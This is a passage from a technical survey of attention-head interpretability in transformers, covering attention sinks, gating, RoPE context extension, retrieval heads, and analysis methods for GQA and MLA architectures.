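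A sink can also affect predictions without carrying any information about the text. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on random sequences in which the last two tokens determined the probabilities of the next one. An induction head can estimate these probabilities by attending to earlier occurrences of the same two tokens and counting what came next. If the pair has occurred only once before, counting alone would assign a probability of 100% to the token that followed it, which is far too confident.

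Statisticians correct for this by adding a small constant, a pseudocount, to every count. D'Angelo and colleagues proved that a beginning-of-sequence marker lets an induction head do the same. If the current pair has occurred $N$ times before, and token $m$ followed it $N(m)$ times, the prediction is

$$P(m) = \frac{N(m) + c}{N + c\,|V|}$$

where $c$ is the pseudocount and $|V|$ the number of possible tokens. With five possible tokens and $c = 1$, a token that followed the pair's only earlier occurrence gets a probability of 33%, and each of the others gets 17%. The marker receives a share $c|V|/(N + c|V|)$ of the attention, which is 83% after one occurrence and 20% after twenty. The weight on the sink therefore shows how little evidence the head has found.

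The trained models predicted almost as well as possible and showed the attention patterns that the proof predicts. But D'Angelo and colleagues fixed the marker's embedding so that it raised every token's probability equally, and they did not test any large language models. A sink with a small value vector could have a related effect, because it shrinks the head's output when there are few matches.

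### How to read a head that has a sink

An analyst should first check where the sink is. It is usually the first token, but Rizwan and colleagues warn that a model with its sink elsewhere would put a low share of its attention on the first token and otherwise behave the same.

The next step is to report attention both with and without the sink. Suppose that in a needle test a head puts 0.90 of its weight on the first token, 0.08 on the needle and 0.02 on everything else. Leaving out the sink, the needle's share is

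$$\frac{0.08}{1 - 0.90} = 0.80$$

so 80% of the head's remaining weight is on the needle. The raw weight of 0.08 makes this head look unimportant. The retrieval score of Wu and colleagues, which looks only at the top token, would miss it completely.

Measuring a head's attention as a share of its non-sink weight can also mislead. A head with 0.9 on the sink and 0.08 on the needle has 80% of its remaining weight on the needle. A head with 0.999 on the sink and 0.0008 on the needle has the same share, but writes about a hundredth as much from the needle. For an induction head that uses the sink as a pseudocount, leaving out the sink would make one earlier match look the same as twenty.

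An analyst can also weight attention by value size, as Elhage and colleagues did in their plots, and express the result as a share:

$$w_{t,j} = \frac{\alpha_{t,j}\,\lVert W_O v_j\rVert}{\sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\,\lVert W_O v_i\rVert}$$

In the first example, suppose the vectors $W_O v_j$ have length 0.1 for the sink, 2 for the needle and 1 for the other tokens. The needle's weighted share is 59% and the sink's is 33%. If the sink's vector had length 1, its share would be 83%, and the analyst could not dismiss it as empty. These shares ignore the vectors' directions, so contributions can still cancel out or have no effect on the answer. LOCOS, which scores heads by how much they raise the answer token, avoids this problem for direct effects.

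Papers also summarise sinks in different ways. Qiu and colleagues report the average weight on the first token, while Barbero and colleagues report the share of heads where that weight exceeds a threshold. Barbero and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3 for their small models and 0.8 for Llama 3.1, so their figures of 65% for a small model and 46% for Llama 3.1 8B are not comparable.

### Removing the first token needs a control

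Deleting the first token to remove the attention sink can break the model. Barbero and colleagues trained a model with a marker that was always the first token, then tested it without the marker. The sinks disappeared and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 130. In a model trained without a fixed marker, leaving the marker out raised the loss only from 2.69 to 2.70. An analyst can cause the same damage by accidentally omitting a marker that was always present in training.

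A model's failure on a needle test after losing its first token doesn't show that the sink carried the needle. The analyst should also measure the model's loss on ordinary text without that token, and compare the damage with the effect of removing a different token.

Blocking attention to the sink causes a different problem, because the softmax redistributes the sink's weight to the other tokens. In the example above, the weight on the needle would rise from 0.08 to 0.80, and the text's contribution to the head's output would become ten times stronger. Setting the sink's value vector to zero in that head is a cleaner test, because it removes only the sink's contribution and leaves the other weights unchanged.

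### Sliding windows that lose the first token

Redistribution also matters when a model trained with dense attention runs with only a window of recent tokens. Xiao and colleagues, who introduced the term "attention sink", discovered this while developing StreamingLLM, a method for processing very long text streams. According to Rizwan and colleagues, the model worked until the first few tokens left the window, when its prediction error rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping four initial tokens in the cache restored normal performance, so many cache policies now keep them.

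Head scores measured with and without the first token in the window come from different conditions. A head can put more weight on the needle when the first token is missing only because the sink is gone. It is safer to compare the needle's share of attention with the sink excluded, though even this is unreliable if the model's predictions have already broken down.

### Learned sink terms

Some developers give the unused weight its own place. In gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, each head $h$ has a learned number $s_h$ that appears only in the denominator of the softmax:

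$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\exp(s_h) + \sum_{i}\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than 1, and the remaining weight goes to a term with no value vector. If the head in the example put its 0.90 on this term, the text would contribute the same output as before. But the needle would now be the real token with the most weight, so the head could get a high retrieval score, whereas the same head with an ordinary sink would score zero. Comparisons of retrieval heads in gpt-oss and Llama should therefore exclude the sink in both models before ranking the tokens.

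The first token can remain a sink even when a model has a learned term to absorb unused attention weight. The Chinese developer MiniMax tried such a term, and *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that it took most of the unused weight in some heads while the first token remained the main sink in others. MiniMax left the term out of the final design, partly for this reason. An analyst should measure both sinks in every head, since either can be the main one.

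### Output gates

A gate lets a head write almost nothing regardless of where it attends. Qiu and colleagues multiplied each number in a head's output by a factor between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token's vector. In their 15-billion-parameter model, this reduced first-token attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. They also trained versions with other kinds of gate:

| Gate | Mean gate value | First-token attention | Largest activation, averaged over layers |
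|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate factor for each number in a head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 |
| One factor per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 |
| Factors shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the value vectors only | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Same factors for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 |
| Factors limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 |

The sink nearly disappeared only when each head had its own gate that depended on the current token and could almost close. This is good evidence for the do-nothing explanation, because the sink became unnecessary once the heads had another way to do nothing. However, the first token still received 4.8% of the attention. An even spread would give it only about 0.2% on average if the test inputs were about as long as the 4,096-token training inputs.

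*Gated Sparse Attention* (Shen and Shen, 2026) reports the same drop from 46.7% to 4.8% in models of 1.7 billion parameters. Its activation sizes and mean gate value also exactly match those of Qiu and colleagues' much larger models, so these figures should not count as an independent replication.

Gates make attention weights less informative about what a head writes. If a gated head puts 0.80 of its attention weight on the needle and its gate multiplies the whole output by 0.1, the head writes as much from the needle as an ungated head with a weight of 0.08 and the same value vector. Analysts who compare gated and ungated models should therefore apply the gate before they measure each token's contribution.

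A model with gated attention can still have a sink. In Rizwan and colleagues' tiny models, the gates stayed mostly open, with a mean value of 0.686, and attention to the first token fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%, a drop well within the variation between training runs. Further training with sparse attention can also remove sinks, so analysts need to measure them in the checkpoint they are studying.

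### Sinks in MLA models and on very long inputs

No one appears to have published measurements of attention sinks in models with multi-head latent attention (MLA). MLA keeps the softmax, so ungated MLA models probably have sinks. It is unknown how strong they are or whether the first token's value vector is as small as in other models.

There also seem to be no measurements of attention sinks at hundreds of thousands of tokens. Qiu and colleagues tested gated attention at 128,000 tokens, but their figures at that length are scores on RULER, a set of long-context tasks. The gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7, so the gated model coped better with the extended context, but these scores don't measure its sinks. Qiu and colleagues' percentages for attention to the first token come from ordinary test text. Rizwan and colleagues therefore overstate the evidence from gated attention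 when they say that published measurements stop at 128,000 tokens.

Rizwan and colleagues plan to measure attention in Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi K2, at seven input lengths from 4,000 to a million tokens. They will consider the sink problem fixed if the first token's average share of attention is below 5% at every length. Longer inputs make this threshold easier to meet because attention is spread over more tokens. In their own ungated model, the first token's share fell from 31.6% at 96 tokens to 12.6% at 768, but it rose from about 7 times to about 16 times what the token would receive if attention were spread evenly. They report 30 and 97 times because their comparison ignores that tokens near the start have few others to attend to. A comparison across lengths should include the share relative to an even spread as well as the raw share.

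Averages for hybrid models need care because they may leave out some layers. Kimi K3's sink measurement covers only its 24 layers with gated MLA, not the 69 with linear attention. The linear layers have no softmax weights to average, but the first token may still have an outsized influence in them. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reconstructed how much each earlier token contributes in Mamba, which keeps a running state instead of using softmax attention. The first token had the largest sink score of any position, and the score increased with depth.

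## Checking heads after the context window has been extended

Developers usually train a model on fairly short inputs and extend its context window later. In models with rotary position encoding (RoPE), the extension normally changes the rotation angles. A head identified before the extension may therefore attend to different tokens afterwards.

### How RoPE encodes distance

RoPE splits a head's query and key vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. With head dimension $d$ and a constant $b$ called the base, pair $r$ (counting from 0) turns by $\omega_r$ radians per token and completes a full turn every $\lambda_r$ tokens:

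$$\omega_r = b^{-2r/d}, \qquad \lambda_r = 2\pi\, b^{2r/d}$$

In the dot product of a query at position $t$ with a key at position $j$, the two rotations combine into one rotation by $\omega_r(t-j)$. Each pair of dimensions therefore contributes to the score in a way that depends only on the content of the two tokens and the distance between them.

A head dimension of 128 gives 64 pairs. The fastest pair turns once every 6.3 tokens, whatever the base. The slowest takes about 54,000 tokens to turn once at a base of 10,000, and about 2.6 million at Llama 3.1's base of 500,000. A head can use a fast pair to distinguish one token back from two, but the pair's angles soon repeat. A slow pair hardly turns between nearby tokens, so a head can use it to compare content almost regardless of distance.

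With a base of 10,000 and a training length of 4,096 tokens, 46 of the 64 pairs complete at least one full turn during training. The other 18 do not, so longer inputs rotate them to angles that did not occur in training. *CoPE* (2026) attributes problems on longer inputs to these slow pairs, since the fast pairs have already been through every angle many times.

### Position interpolation, a larger base and YaRN

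Position interpolation divides every frequency by the extension factor $s$. If $s = 8$, a distance of 32,000 tokens produces the same angles that 4,000 tokens produced before. Raising the base slows the pairs unevenly, with no effect on the fastest and the largest effect on the slowest. YaRN, another widely used method, leaves the fast pairs alone, divides the slowest frequencies by $s$, and blends the two treatments in between. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, write each method as a factor that multiplies $\omega_r$:

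$$\gamma_r^{\text{PI}} = \frac{1}{s}, \qquad \gamma_r^{\text{base}} = \left(\frac{1}{s}\right)^{2r/(d-2)}, \qquad \gamma_r^{\text{YaRN}} = \frac{1-\kappa_r}{s} + \kappa_r$$

Here $\kappa_r$ falls from 1 for fast pairs to 0 for slow ones. The middle formula is a common rule that picks the new base so that the slowest pair slows down by exactly $s$. For an eightfold extension from a base of 10,000, the new base is about 83,000, and the pairs take this many tokens to complete a turn:

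| Pair | Original | Position interpolation | Larger base | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 6.3 | 50 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Middle ($r = 32$) | 628 | 5,027 | about 1,800 | Between 628 and 5,027 |
| Slowest | 54,000 | 435,000 | 435,000 | 435,000 |

Developers can also choose a much larger base than this rule gives. *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (2023) reports that Llama 2 could handle more than 100,000 tokens after further training on 4,000-token inputs with a base above 600,000. Each base had a clear limit, beyond which predictions became much worse.

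Some context-extension methods give each head its own scaling ratio, so two heads in the same layer can change by different amounts. *AdaRoPE* (2026) describes one such method, Ms-PoE. In models with multi-head latent attention (MLA), only a separate position channel rotates, so the extension changes only that channel's contribution to the attention score.

### Which heads the new frequencies should disturb

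Previous-token heads depend mainly on the fast pairs. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, studied heads that attend a fixed number of tokens back, whatever the text says. For each distance $\Delta$, they average the weight that a head places exactly $\Delta$ tokens back in an input of $N$ tokens:

$$S_\Delta(h) = \frac{1}{N-\Delta}\sum_{t=\Delta+1}^{N} \alpha^{h}_{t,\,t-\Delta}$$

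A head counts as having a fixed offset if this score averages at least 0.1 over 500 prompts. Cheng and colleagues cut the prompts to 6,000 tokens so that context extension would not affect the measurement, and ignored the first four positions because of attention sinks. Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B all had such heads, with offsets of 0 to 4 tokens. On random tokens, most of these heads kept more than half of their score.

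In these heads, the queries or the keys are almost the same for every token before rotation, so content hardly affects the score. The score is close to a sum of waves, $\sum_r A_r\cos(\omega_r\Delta + \varphi_r)$, that peaks at the head's preferred distance. Cheng and colleagues stopped some of the pairs from rotating, and the fixed-offset score fell most when they stopped fast pairs and least when they stopped slow ones.

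This formula predicts what position interpolation does to a previous-token head before any further training. If $s = 8$, the head gives the token eight back the score it used to give the token one back, and it scores the tokens seven and nine back almost as high. The head would spread its attention around the wrong token. A larger base or YaRN should leave the head nearly intact.

Heads that match content rely more on slow pairs, which all three methods slow further. The angle of a pair changes by $(1-\gamma_r)\,\omega_r\Delta$, so the change grows with distance. Gelberg and colleagues applied YaRN without further training and found that heads with positional patterns kept nearly the same average attention, but a content-matching head redistributed its weight among the tokens of the needle. At twice the training length, the model still predicted ordinary text well but missed needles outside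 its original window, as if the input had been cropped. Good prediction of ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that retrieval heads still work.

Gelberg and colleagues argue that this failure is inevitable when developers only rescale a model's frequencies. But developers normally also train the model further on long inputs, and this experiment does not show how that training affects the heads.

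An induction circuit needs fast pairs for its previous-token head and slower pairs for its induction head, which matches content from far away. If induction fails after an extension, either head could be the cause.

### Separate frequency bands for position and retrieval

The division between fast pairs for position and slow pairs for content is only approximate. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Shi, Yin and Li, 2026) tested it in individual heads with two interventions. The RoPE Frequency Importance Score (RFIS) measures how much a head's attention weights change when a pair's contribution is removed from the scores. RoPE Positional Dependence (RPD) measures how much they change when the pair still contributes but stops rotating. A pair with a high RFIS carries position if its RPD is also high, and content if its RPD is low.

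In Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B, Shi and colleagues found a band of fairly slow rotary pairs that separates retrieval from position. Heads with a high QRscore, which measures attention from a question to the relevant passages, relied mostly on pairs slower than this band, whose rotation mattered little. Other heads relied on the band and on faster pairs for position. Many heads used both groups of pairs, so an analyst can't assume that a retrieval head ignores position.

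The position of the band depends on the training length. In models with 380 million parameters trained on 2,048-token inputs, the pairs in the band took about 2,650 to 4,080 tokens to turn once, whether the base was 10,000 or a million. Training on 4,096-token inputs moved the band to about 6,300 tokens per turn. Qwen3-4B, whose last pretraining stage raised the input length from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, has several bands at different depths. Some layers may have kept the scale of the shorter inputs, but the public training history is not enough to confirm this or rule it out.

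Stopping the band's rotation also makes retrieval worse. In one of the small models, it lowered the average score on six retrieval tasks from 27.7% to 21.6%, while commonsense scores hardly changed. An extension can therefore harm retrieval through heads that track position as well as through heads that match content.

You can't tell how a head uses a pair from the pair's speed alone. Shi and colleagues found that many slow pairs in Gemma 7B carried position, including some that take about 35,000 tokens to complete a turn, although the model was trained on inputs of only about 8,000 tokens. Barbero and colleagues had earlier linked these slow pairs to content because the queries and keys were large in them.

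Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, argue that models learn which frequencies to use from the distances in their training data. A pair can order distances without ambiguity only up to half a turn, so if the relevant information lies up to $W$ tokens back, the most useful frequency is $\pi/W$. They tested this by training small models on noisy sequences made of blocks, with all tokens in a block sharing an underlying value. As they increased the block length $B$ from 32 to 2,048 tokens, the average frequency the models used fell roughly as $3.02/B$, close to the predicted $\pi/B$.

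Their theory also predicts when position interpolation should help. Interpolation lets each pair cover longer distances but makes nearby positions harder to distinguish, so it suits tasks whose relevant distances grow with the input. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie find that natural language roughly has this property. A previous-token head does not benefit, because the previous token is always one position back, however long the input is.

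### Retrieval heads after further training

The best evidence that heads persist comes from Wu and colleagues, who introduced the retrieval score. They compared Llama-2-7B, which has a 4,000-token window, with a version trained further to extend the window to 80,000 tokens, and Yi-6B with its 200,000-token version. The same heads had high scores before and after. The Pearson correlation between a base model's scores and those of its variants was above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 between different model families.

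This result makes it reasonable to start with the base model's list of retrieval heads. It does not show that every head on the list is still a retrieval head in the extended model, because a few heads with very high scores can dominate a Pearson correlation when about half of all heads score zero. The standard version of the test also uses inputs of up to 50,000 tokens, far beyond the base model's window. A stricter comparison would score both models on inputs that fit in both context windows.

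Even if the same heads copy the needle in both models, the two models may use different information to find it.

### How the position scheme changes retrieval

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, distinguish three ways to find an item in a list. Suppose a prompt states that the key is in box B, the hat in box C, the pen in box A and the cup in box D, and asks where the cup is. A second prompt puts the hat first, in box A, and asks where the hat is. The experimenter copies the residual stream at a middle layer from the second run into the first, and the new answer identifies the mechanism:

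- Positional retrieval copies the item's place in the list. The hat came first in the second prompt, so the model answers "B", the first box in the original prompt.
- Lexical retrieval uses the item's name. The model looks up the hat in the original prompt and answers "C".
- Reflexive retrieval uses a pointer to the answer itself, so the model answers "A".

If the answer remains "D", the patch had no effect. Enouen and Galhotra repeat the test many times, with 20 items per prompt, and compute the positional ratio from the shares of positional ($P$), lexical ($L$) and reflexive ($R$) answers:

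$$r_{\text{pos}} = \frac{P}{L+R}$$

They applied this measure to 22 models on 29 tasks. Thirteen models used the same RoPE scheme in every layer, and nine varied it:

| Model | Most layers | Remaining layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | RoPE with base 10,000, sliding window | RoPE with base 1 million |
| Gemma 4 | RoPE with base 10,000, sliding window | RoPE with base 1 million, on only some of the pairs |
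| SmolLM3 | RoPE with base 5 million | No RoPE |
| Command R7B | RoPE with base 50,000, sliding window | No RoPE |

The ratio was at least 0.59 in every model with uniform RoPE and at most 0.53 in every mixed model. This gap is narrow compared with the full range, which ran from 0.28 in the smallest Gemma 4 to 1.85 in Qwen2.5 72B. The models also differ in training data and size, so this comparison alone cannot show that the position scheme causes the difference.

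A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Enouen and Galhotra tested three models with 665 million parameters and the same training settings, first after training on 16,000-token inputs and again after an extension to 32,000. They measured the ratio on the box task alone. Two needle tests, run at each checkpoint's full length, asked for one key among three similar ones (two of the four words in each key were the same) or for all the values stored under a key. Each cell gives the result before and after the extension:

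| Model | Positional ratio | One of several similar keys | All values of a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE and dense attention in every layer | 0.30 → 0.26 | 84.6% → 82.6% | 35.0% → 25.2% |
| RoPE in every layer, sliding window in half | 0.40 → 0.27 | 75.4% → 57.4% | 44.0% → 26.4% |
| RoPE only in the sliding-window half | 0.14 → 0.13 | 57.4% → 46.8% | 80.8% → 53.8% |

Removing RoPE from the dense layers about halved the positional ratio, while adding sliding windows alone did not lower it. Extending the context window changed the ratio much less in the model with dense attention throughout. It lowered the ratio by a third in the model with RoPE and sliding windows, so even doubling the window can change the balance. These are small models, and the box task favours lexical retrieval, so their ratios are not comparable with those of the 22 larger models.

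Probe results suggest a reason for the difference. At 16,000 tokens, a linear probe could read an item's place in the list with 94.8% accuracy in the model with dense attention and RoPE throughout, but only 82.7% in the model without RoPE in its dense layers. Accuracy for the item's name was about 99% in both. Enouen and Galhotra propose that places in a list are harder to represent when RoPE covers only short windows, so models rely more on names. They have not yet tested this by varying the window size.

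An analyst who extends a mixed model should also check what the extension changed. Layers without RoPE have no frequencies to rescale. In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) extended mixed models without further training by limiting the RoPE heads to the latest 4,000 tokens and sharpening the scores of the other heads to counter dilution. This worked much better than rescaling the frequencies. Models that combined sliding windows with RoPE-free layers did best without further training, but they fell behind models with linear attention after training on 32,000-token inputs. The way a design behaves when extended without further training may therefore not predict how it behaves after that training.

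### Comparing a base and an extended checkpoint

The analyst should first record the rotary base, the scaling method and any differences in these settings between layers or heads. If the base checkpoint is available, the analyst can usefully run it with the new frequencies but no further training. Differences between this version and the original come from the frequencies, while differences between this version and the fully extended model come from the training.

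Heads with the same layer and index are comparable because the extended model started from the base model's weights. The analyst scores every head in both checkpoints on the same inputs, at several lengths within the original window, and scores the extended model on longer inputs as well. For induction, the repeated string should appear both immediately after the original and thousands of tokens later. Scoring the previous-token head separately shows which part of the induction circuit changed. After position interpolation, that score should cover distances up to at least $s$ tokens, since the head's attention peak may have moved.

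The test lengths should be close together. Shi and colleagues trained one small model on 2,048-token inputs, without the slowest rotations. It found 99% of needles at 2,560 tokens, 24% at 3,072 and 83% at 4,096, so a test at 4,096 alone would have missed the failure at 3,072.

Next, the analyst computes the rank correlation of the two sets of scores, which prevents a few very high scores from dominating the result. The analyst should leave out heads that score zero in both checkpoints, because the many ties would obscure changes among the other heads. Random variation between inputs also lowers the correlation, so it helps to compare the result with the correlation between the base model's scores on two halves of the test set. If that is only 0.85, a correlation of 0.83 between the checkpoints is not evidence of change.

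Finally, the analyst ablates both checkpoints' top heads in both models, with random heads as a control, and repeats the ablation in the extended model beyond the original window. The possible results look like this:

| Head | Scores on the same short inputs | Ablation on short inputs | Beyond the original window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | High in both checkpoints | Harms both | High score, and ablation still does harm |
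| Lost | High only in the base | Harms only the base | Low score, and ablation has little effect |
| Moved | High at one index in the base and at another in the extended model | Harms each model at its own index, on the same questions | The new index scores high and matters |
| Newly formed | High only in the extended model, with no matching loss elsewhere | Harms only the extended model | High score, and ablation does harm |

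A head that scores high only on long inputs may already exist in the base model, where short inputs may not require it, so the analyst should also try short inputs with many competing passages. A head that works on short inputs but fails on long ones has a limited range, and calling it lost would be misleading.

A head kept after extension may still take part in a different mechanism than before. Enouen and Galhotra's patching test can detect this if it is run with the same tasks on the checkpoints from before and after extension. Needle tests beyond the original window should include similar keys as well as a single distinctive needle, because a model that relies on names can find the distinctive needle but confuse similar keys.

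## Analysing heads that share or compress their keys and values

The scores and ablations described so far assume that each head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention (GQA), several heads share them, and in multi-head latent attention (MLA), all heads in a layer compute theirs from one latent vector per token. An analyst can still study a single head in either design, but changing a shared vector affects every head that uses it.

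### Query heads and groups in GQA

In GQA, each query head has its own query and output matrices, but the heads in a group share one set of keys and values, called a KV head. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, has 12 query heads and two KV heads in each layer, so query heads 0 to 5 share the first KV head and query heads 6 to 11 share the second. For query head $h$ in group $g$, the query-key circuit is $(W_Q^h)^\top W_K^g$ and the value-output circuit is $W_O^h W_V^g$.

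Two query heads in the same group can attend to different tokens, and they can write different information from the same token. So each query head should be scored individually, and the induction and retrieval scores need no changes.

Ablation needs more care. Zeroing a query head's output just before its output matrix removes that head without affecting the rest of its group. Zeroing the KV head's values removes the output of every head in the group, including any with unrelated functions, so it is the right test for questions about the shared keys and values, such as how much the model depends on one part of its KV cache.

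### Does GQA concentrate circuits in fewer heads?

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that GQA makes large models easier to analyse, because a task depends on fewer heads. The paper compares three Pythia models, which use ordinary attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use GQA. In the name task, the model has to complete "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with "Mary". The other tasks are continuing a repeated random sequence and recalling facts, such as the capital of France. For each task, Venkatesh ablated heads one after another until the model had lost 80% of its performance. The two larger models in each family needed this many ablations:

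| Model | Query heads removed per ablation | Name task | Induction | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The problem is in the second column, because ablating one KV head removes every query head that shares it, according to the paper's appendix. The name task takes the removal of six or seven query heads in Qwen2.5 and only two or three in Pythia. On induction, six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B could remove up to 36 query heads, compared with 22 in Pythia-1.4B. The reported concentration on these two tasks may come entirely from removing more query heads per ablation.

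The gap in factual recall is too large for this explanation, but it is unclear what the ablation damaged. In both of these Qwen2.5 models, the critical group is in the first layer, and the same group ranked highest on the name task and on factual recall. Every later layer depends on the first one, so losing a quarter or half of its heads could harm the model's performance in general. Venkatesh's reported control ablations were in other layers. Ablating the first layer's other groups and measuring the loss on ordinary text would test whether it did.

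General damage could also explain why the critical group in Qwen2.5 stayed the same for easy and hard facts. Venkatesh considers this stability promising for safety monitoring. Pythia-6.9B, by contrast, needed 93 ablations on facts that all three Pythia models could recall, but only 4 on the larger set of facts that it could recall.

The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The factual prompts differed too. Pythia completed sentences while Qwen2.5 answered questions, and each family had its own list of shared facts. The paper also gives conflicting counts of the ablations needed for factual recall in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, eight in the text and one in the table. A fair test would train matched models with and without GQA and ablate the same number of query heads in each. The paper is better evidence that one shared group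 can be a single point of failure than that GQA makes circuits simpler.

### How MLA computes an attention score

In DeepSeek-V3, each layer has 128 heads and a residual stream of 7,168 numbers. DeepSeek (2024) describes the computation in these steps.

First, the layer compresses the residual stream $x_j$ at each token to a latent vector $z_j$ of 512 numbers and normalises it:

$$z_j = \text{norm}(W_D\, x_j)$$

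Each head $h$ then expands the latent vector into its own key and value, of 128 numbers each:

$$k_j^h = W_{UK}^h\, z_j, \qquad v_j^h = W_{UV}^h\, z_j$$

RoPE rotates neither of them. Position comes from a separate key of 64 numbers, $k_j^R$, which the layer computes directly from $x_j$ and rotates according to the token's position. All 128 heads share this position key.

On the query side, the layer compresses $x_t$ to 1,536 numbers and normalises the result. From this, each head computes a content query $q_t^h$ of 128 numbers and a rotated position query $q_t^{R,h}$ of 64. The attention score adds the two matches:

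$$s_{t,j}^h = \frac{q_t^h \cdot k_j^h + q_t^{R,h} \cdot k_j^R}{\sqrt{128+64}}$$

The softmax and the weighted average of the values then work as in ordinary attention. McCormick (2025) notes in *Output Latent Spaces in Multihead Attention* that Kimi K2 compresses to the same sizes.

### The absorbed form

A head doesn't need to compute its keys, because the matrix that makes them can move to the query side:

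$$q_t^h \cdot (W_{UK}^h z_j) = \big((W_{UK}^h)^\top q_t^h\big) \cdot z_j$$

The expression in the large brackets is a vector of 512 numbers that acts directly on the latent vectors. McCormick (2025), in *The Inner Workings of Multihead Latent Attention (MLA)*, calls it the pattern vector. For example, take the latent vector (4, −1) and a head that makes a one-number key with the matrix (1, 2). The key is 4 − 2 = 2, so a query of 3 gives a score of 6. In the absorbed form, the pattern vector is 3 × (1, 2) = (3, 6), and its dot product with (4, −1) is also 12 − 6 = 6.

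The values can disappear in the same way. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast models can generate text, notes that the value expansion can merge with the output matrix:

$$\text{output}_t^h = W_O^h W_{UV}^h \sum_{j} \alpha_{t,j}^h\, z_j$$

The head averages latent vectors, and one combined matrix turns the average into what it writes.

The absorbed form is also why there is a separate position key. If RoPE rotated the ordinary keys, a rotation that depends on the two tokens' positions would sit between the query matrix and the key matrix. The two matrices could no longer merge into one fixed matrix, as *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) explains. Keeping position in its own small key leaves the content part free of rotations.

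With 128 heads and ordinary attention, each layer would store 128 × (128 + 128) = 32,768 values per token. MLA stores only the latent vector and the position key, which take 512 + 64 = 576 values, about 57 times fewer. Over DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per value, this shrinks the cache for 131,072 tokens from about 524 gigabytes to about 9. But each content score takes 512 multiplications instead of 128. McCormick argues that this is worthwhile because reading the cache from memory is often slower than the arithmetic.

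### The two circuits in MLA

The query-key circuit now has two parts. If $W_{DQ}$ compresses the query side and $W_{UQ}^h$ expands it for one head, the content part is

$$(W_{UQ}^h W_{DQ})^\top\, W_{UK}^h W_D$$

and the position part, for tokens a distance $\Delta$ apart, is

$$(W_{QR}^h W_{DQ})^\top\, R(\Delta)\, W_{KR}$$

Here $W_{QR}^h$ makes the head's position query, $W_{KR}$ makes the shared position key, and $R(\Delta)$ is the rotation. The value-output circuit is $W_O^h W_{UV}^h W_D$.

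These products leave out the normalisation of the compressed vectors. Its learned factors can be folded into the matrices, but it also divides each vector by its size, which varies from token to token. This division changes the balance between content and position in the score, because the position key is not normalised. An analysis based on the weights alone is therefore approximate, and one that uses recorded latent vectors is more reliable.

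An analyst can compute the two parts of the score separately for each head. A previous-token head should get its peak score mainly from the position part, and an induction head mainly from the content part. But the layer computes the position key from the residual stream, so this key can also carry information about the token, and a head could use it to match content.

All heads in a layer read their content keys and values from the same 512 directions of a 7,168-dimensional residual stream. McCormick wonders whether this makes the heads more similar in function, but leaves the question open.

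### Where to place the hooks

A hook is a piece of code that records or changes an internal value while the model runs. *Anatomy of an LLM* walks through DeepSeek-V3's unabsorbed code, which expands the normalised latent vector into separate keys and values for every head and gives each head a copy of the position key. Researchers can then use hooks on a head much as they would in ordinary attention.

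Fast implementations use the absorbed form and never create per-head keys or values, so an analyst cannot hook them directly. The analyst can instead record the normalised latent vectors, the position keys and the queries, and rebuild any head's keys, values and attention weights from them. Methods that score what a head writes also need values computed from the latent vectors. In LOCOS, which measures how much each token raises the score of the answer, $W_{UV}^h z_j$ replaces $W_V x_j$. It is sensible to check on a short input that the absorbed and unabsorbed implementations give the same output before trusting rebuilt weights on a long one.

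### What small MLA models show about heads

In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Learning Dynamics*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained two models of 130 million parameters on the same 2.2 billion tokens, one with ordinary attention and one with MLA and a shared position key. The two predicted text about equally well, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 26.89 and 26.86. In the ordinary model, early layers spread attention about as widely as an even split over 16 tokens, while a layer near the middle narrowed it to the equivalent of fewer than three. The MLA model's layers covered a smaller range, with a lower maximum spread and a higher minimum.

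A threshold chosen on models with ordinary attention may therefore select a different share of heads in an MLA model. However, Jha and Reagen did not identify what any head does, and their inputs were only 256 tokens long.

Dhruvil S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, looked for heads with particular functions in an MLA model they had trained. The model has 114 million parameters, 24 layers, eight heads per layer and a 128-dimensional latent vector. They trained it on web text, code and mathematics, then on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They also used stories for the analysis.

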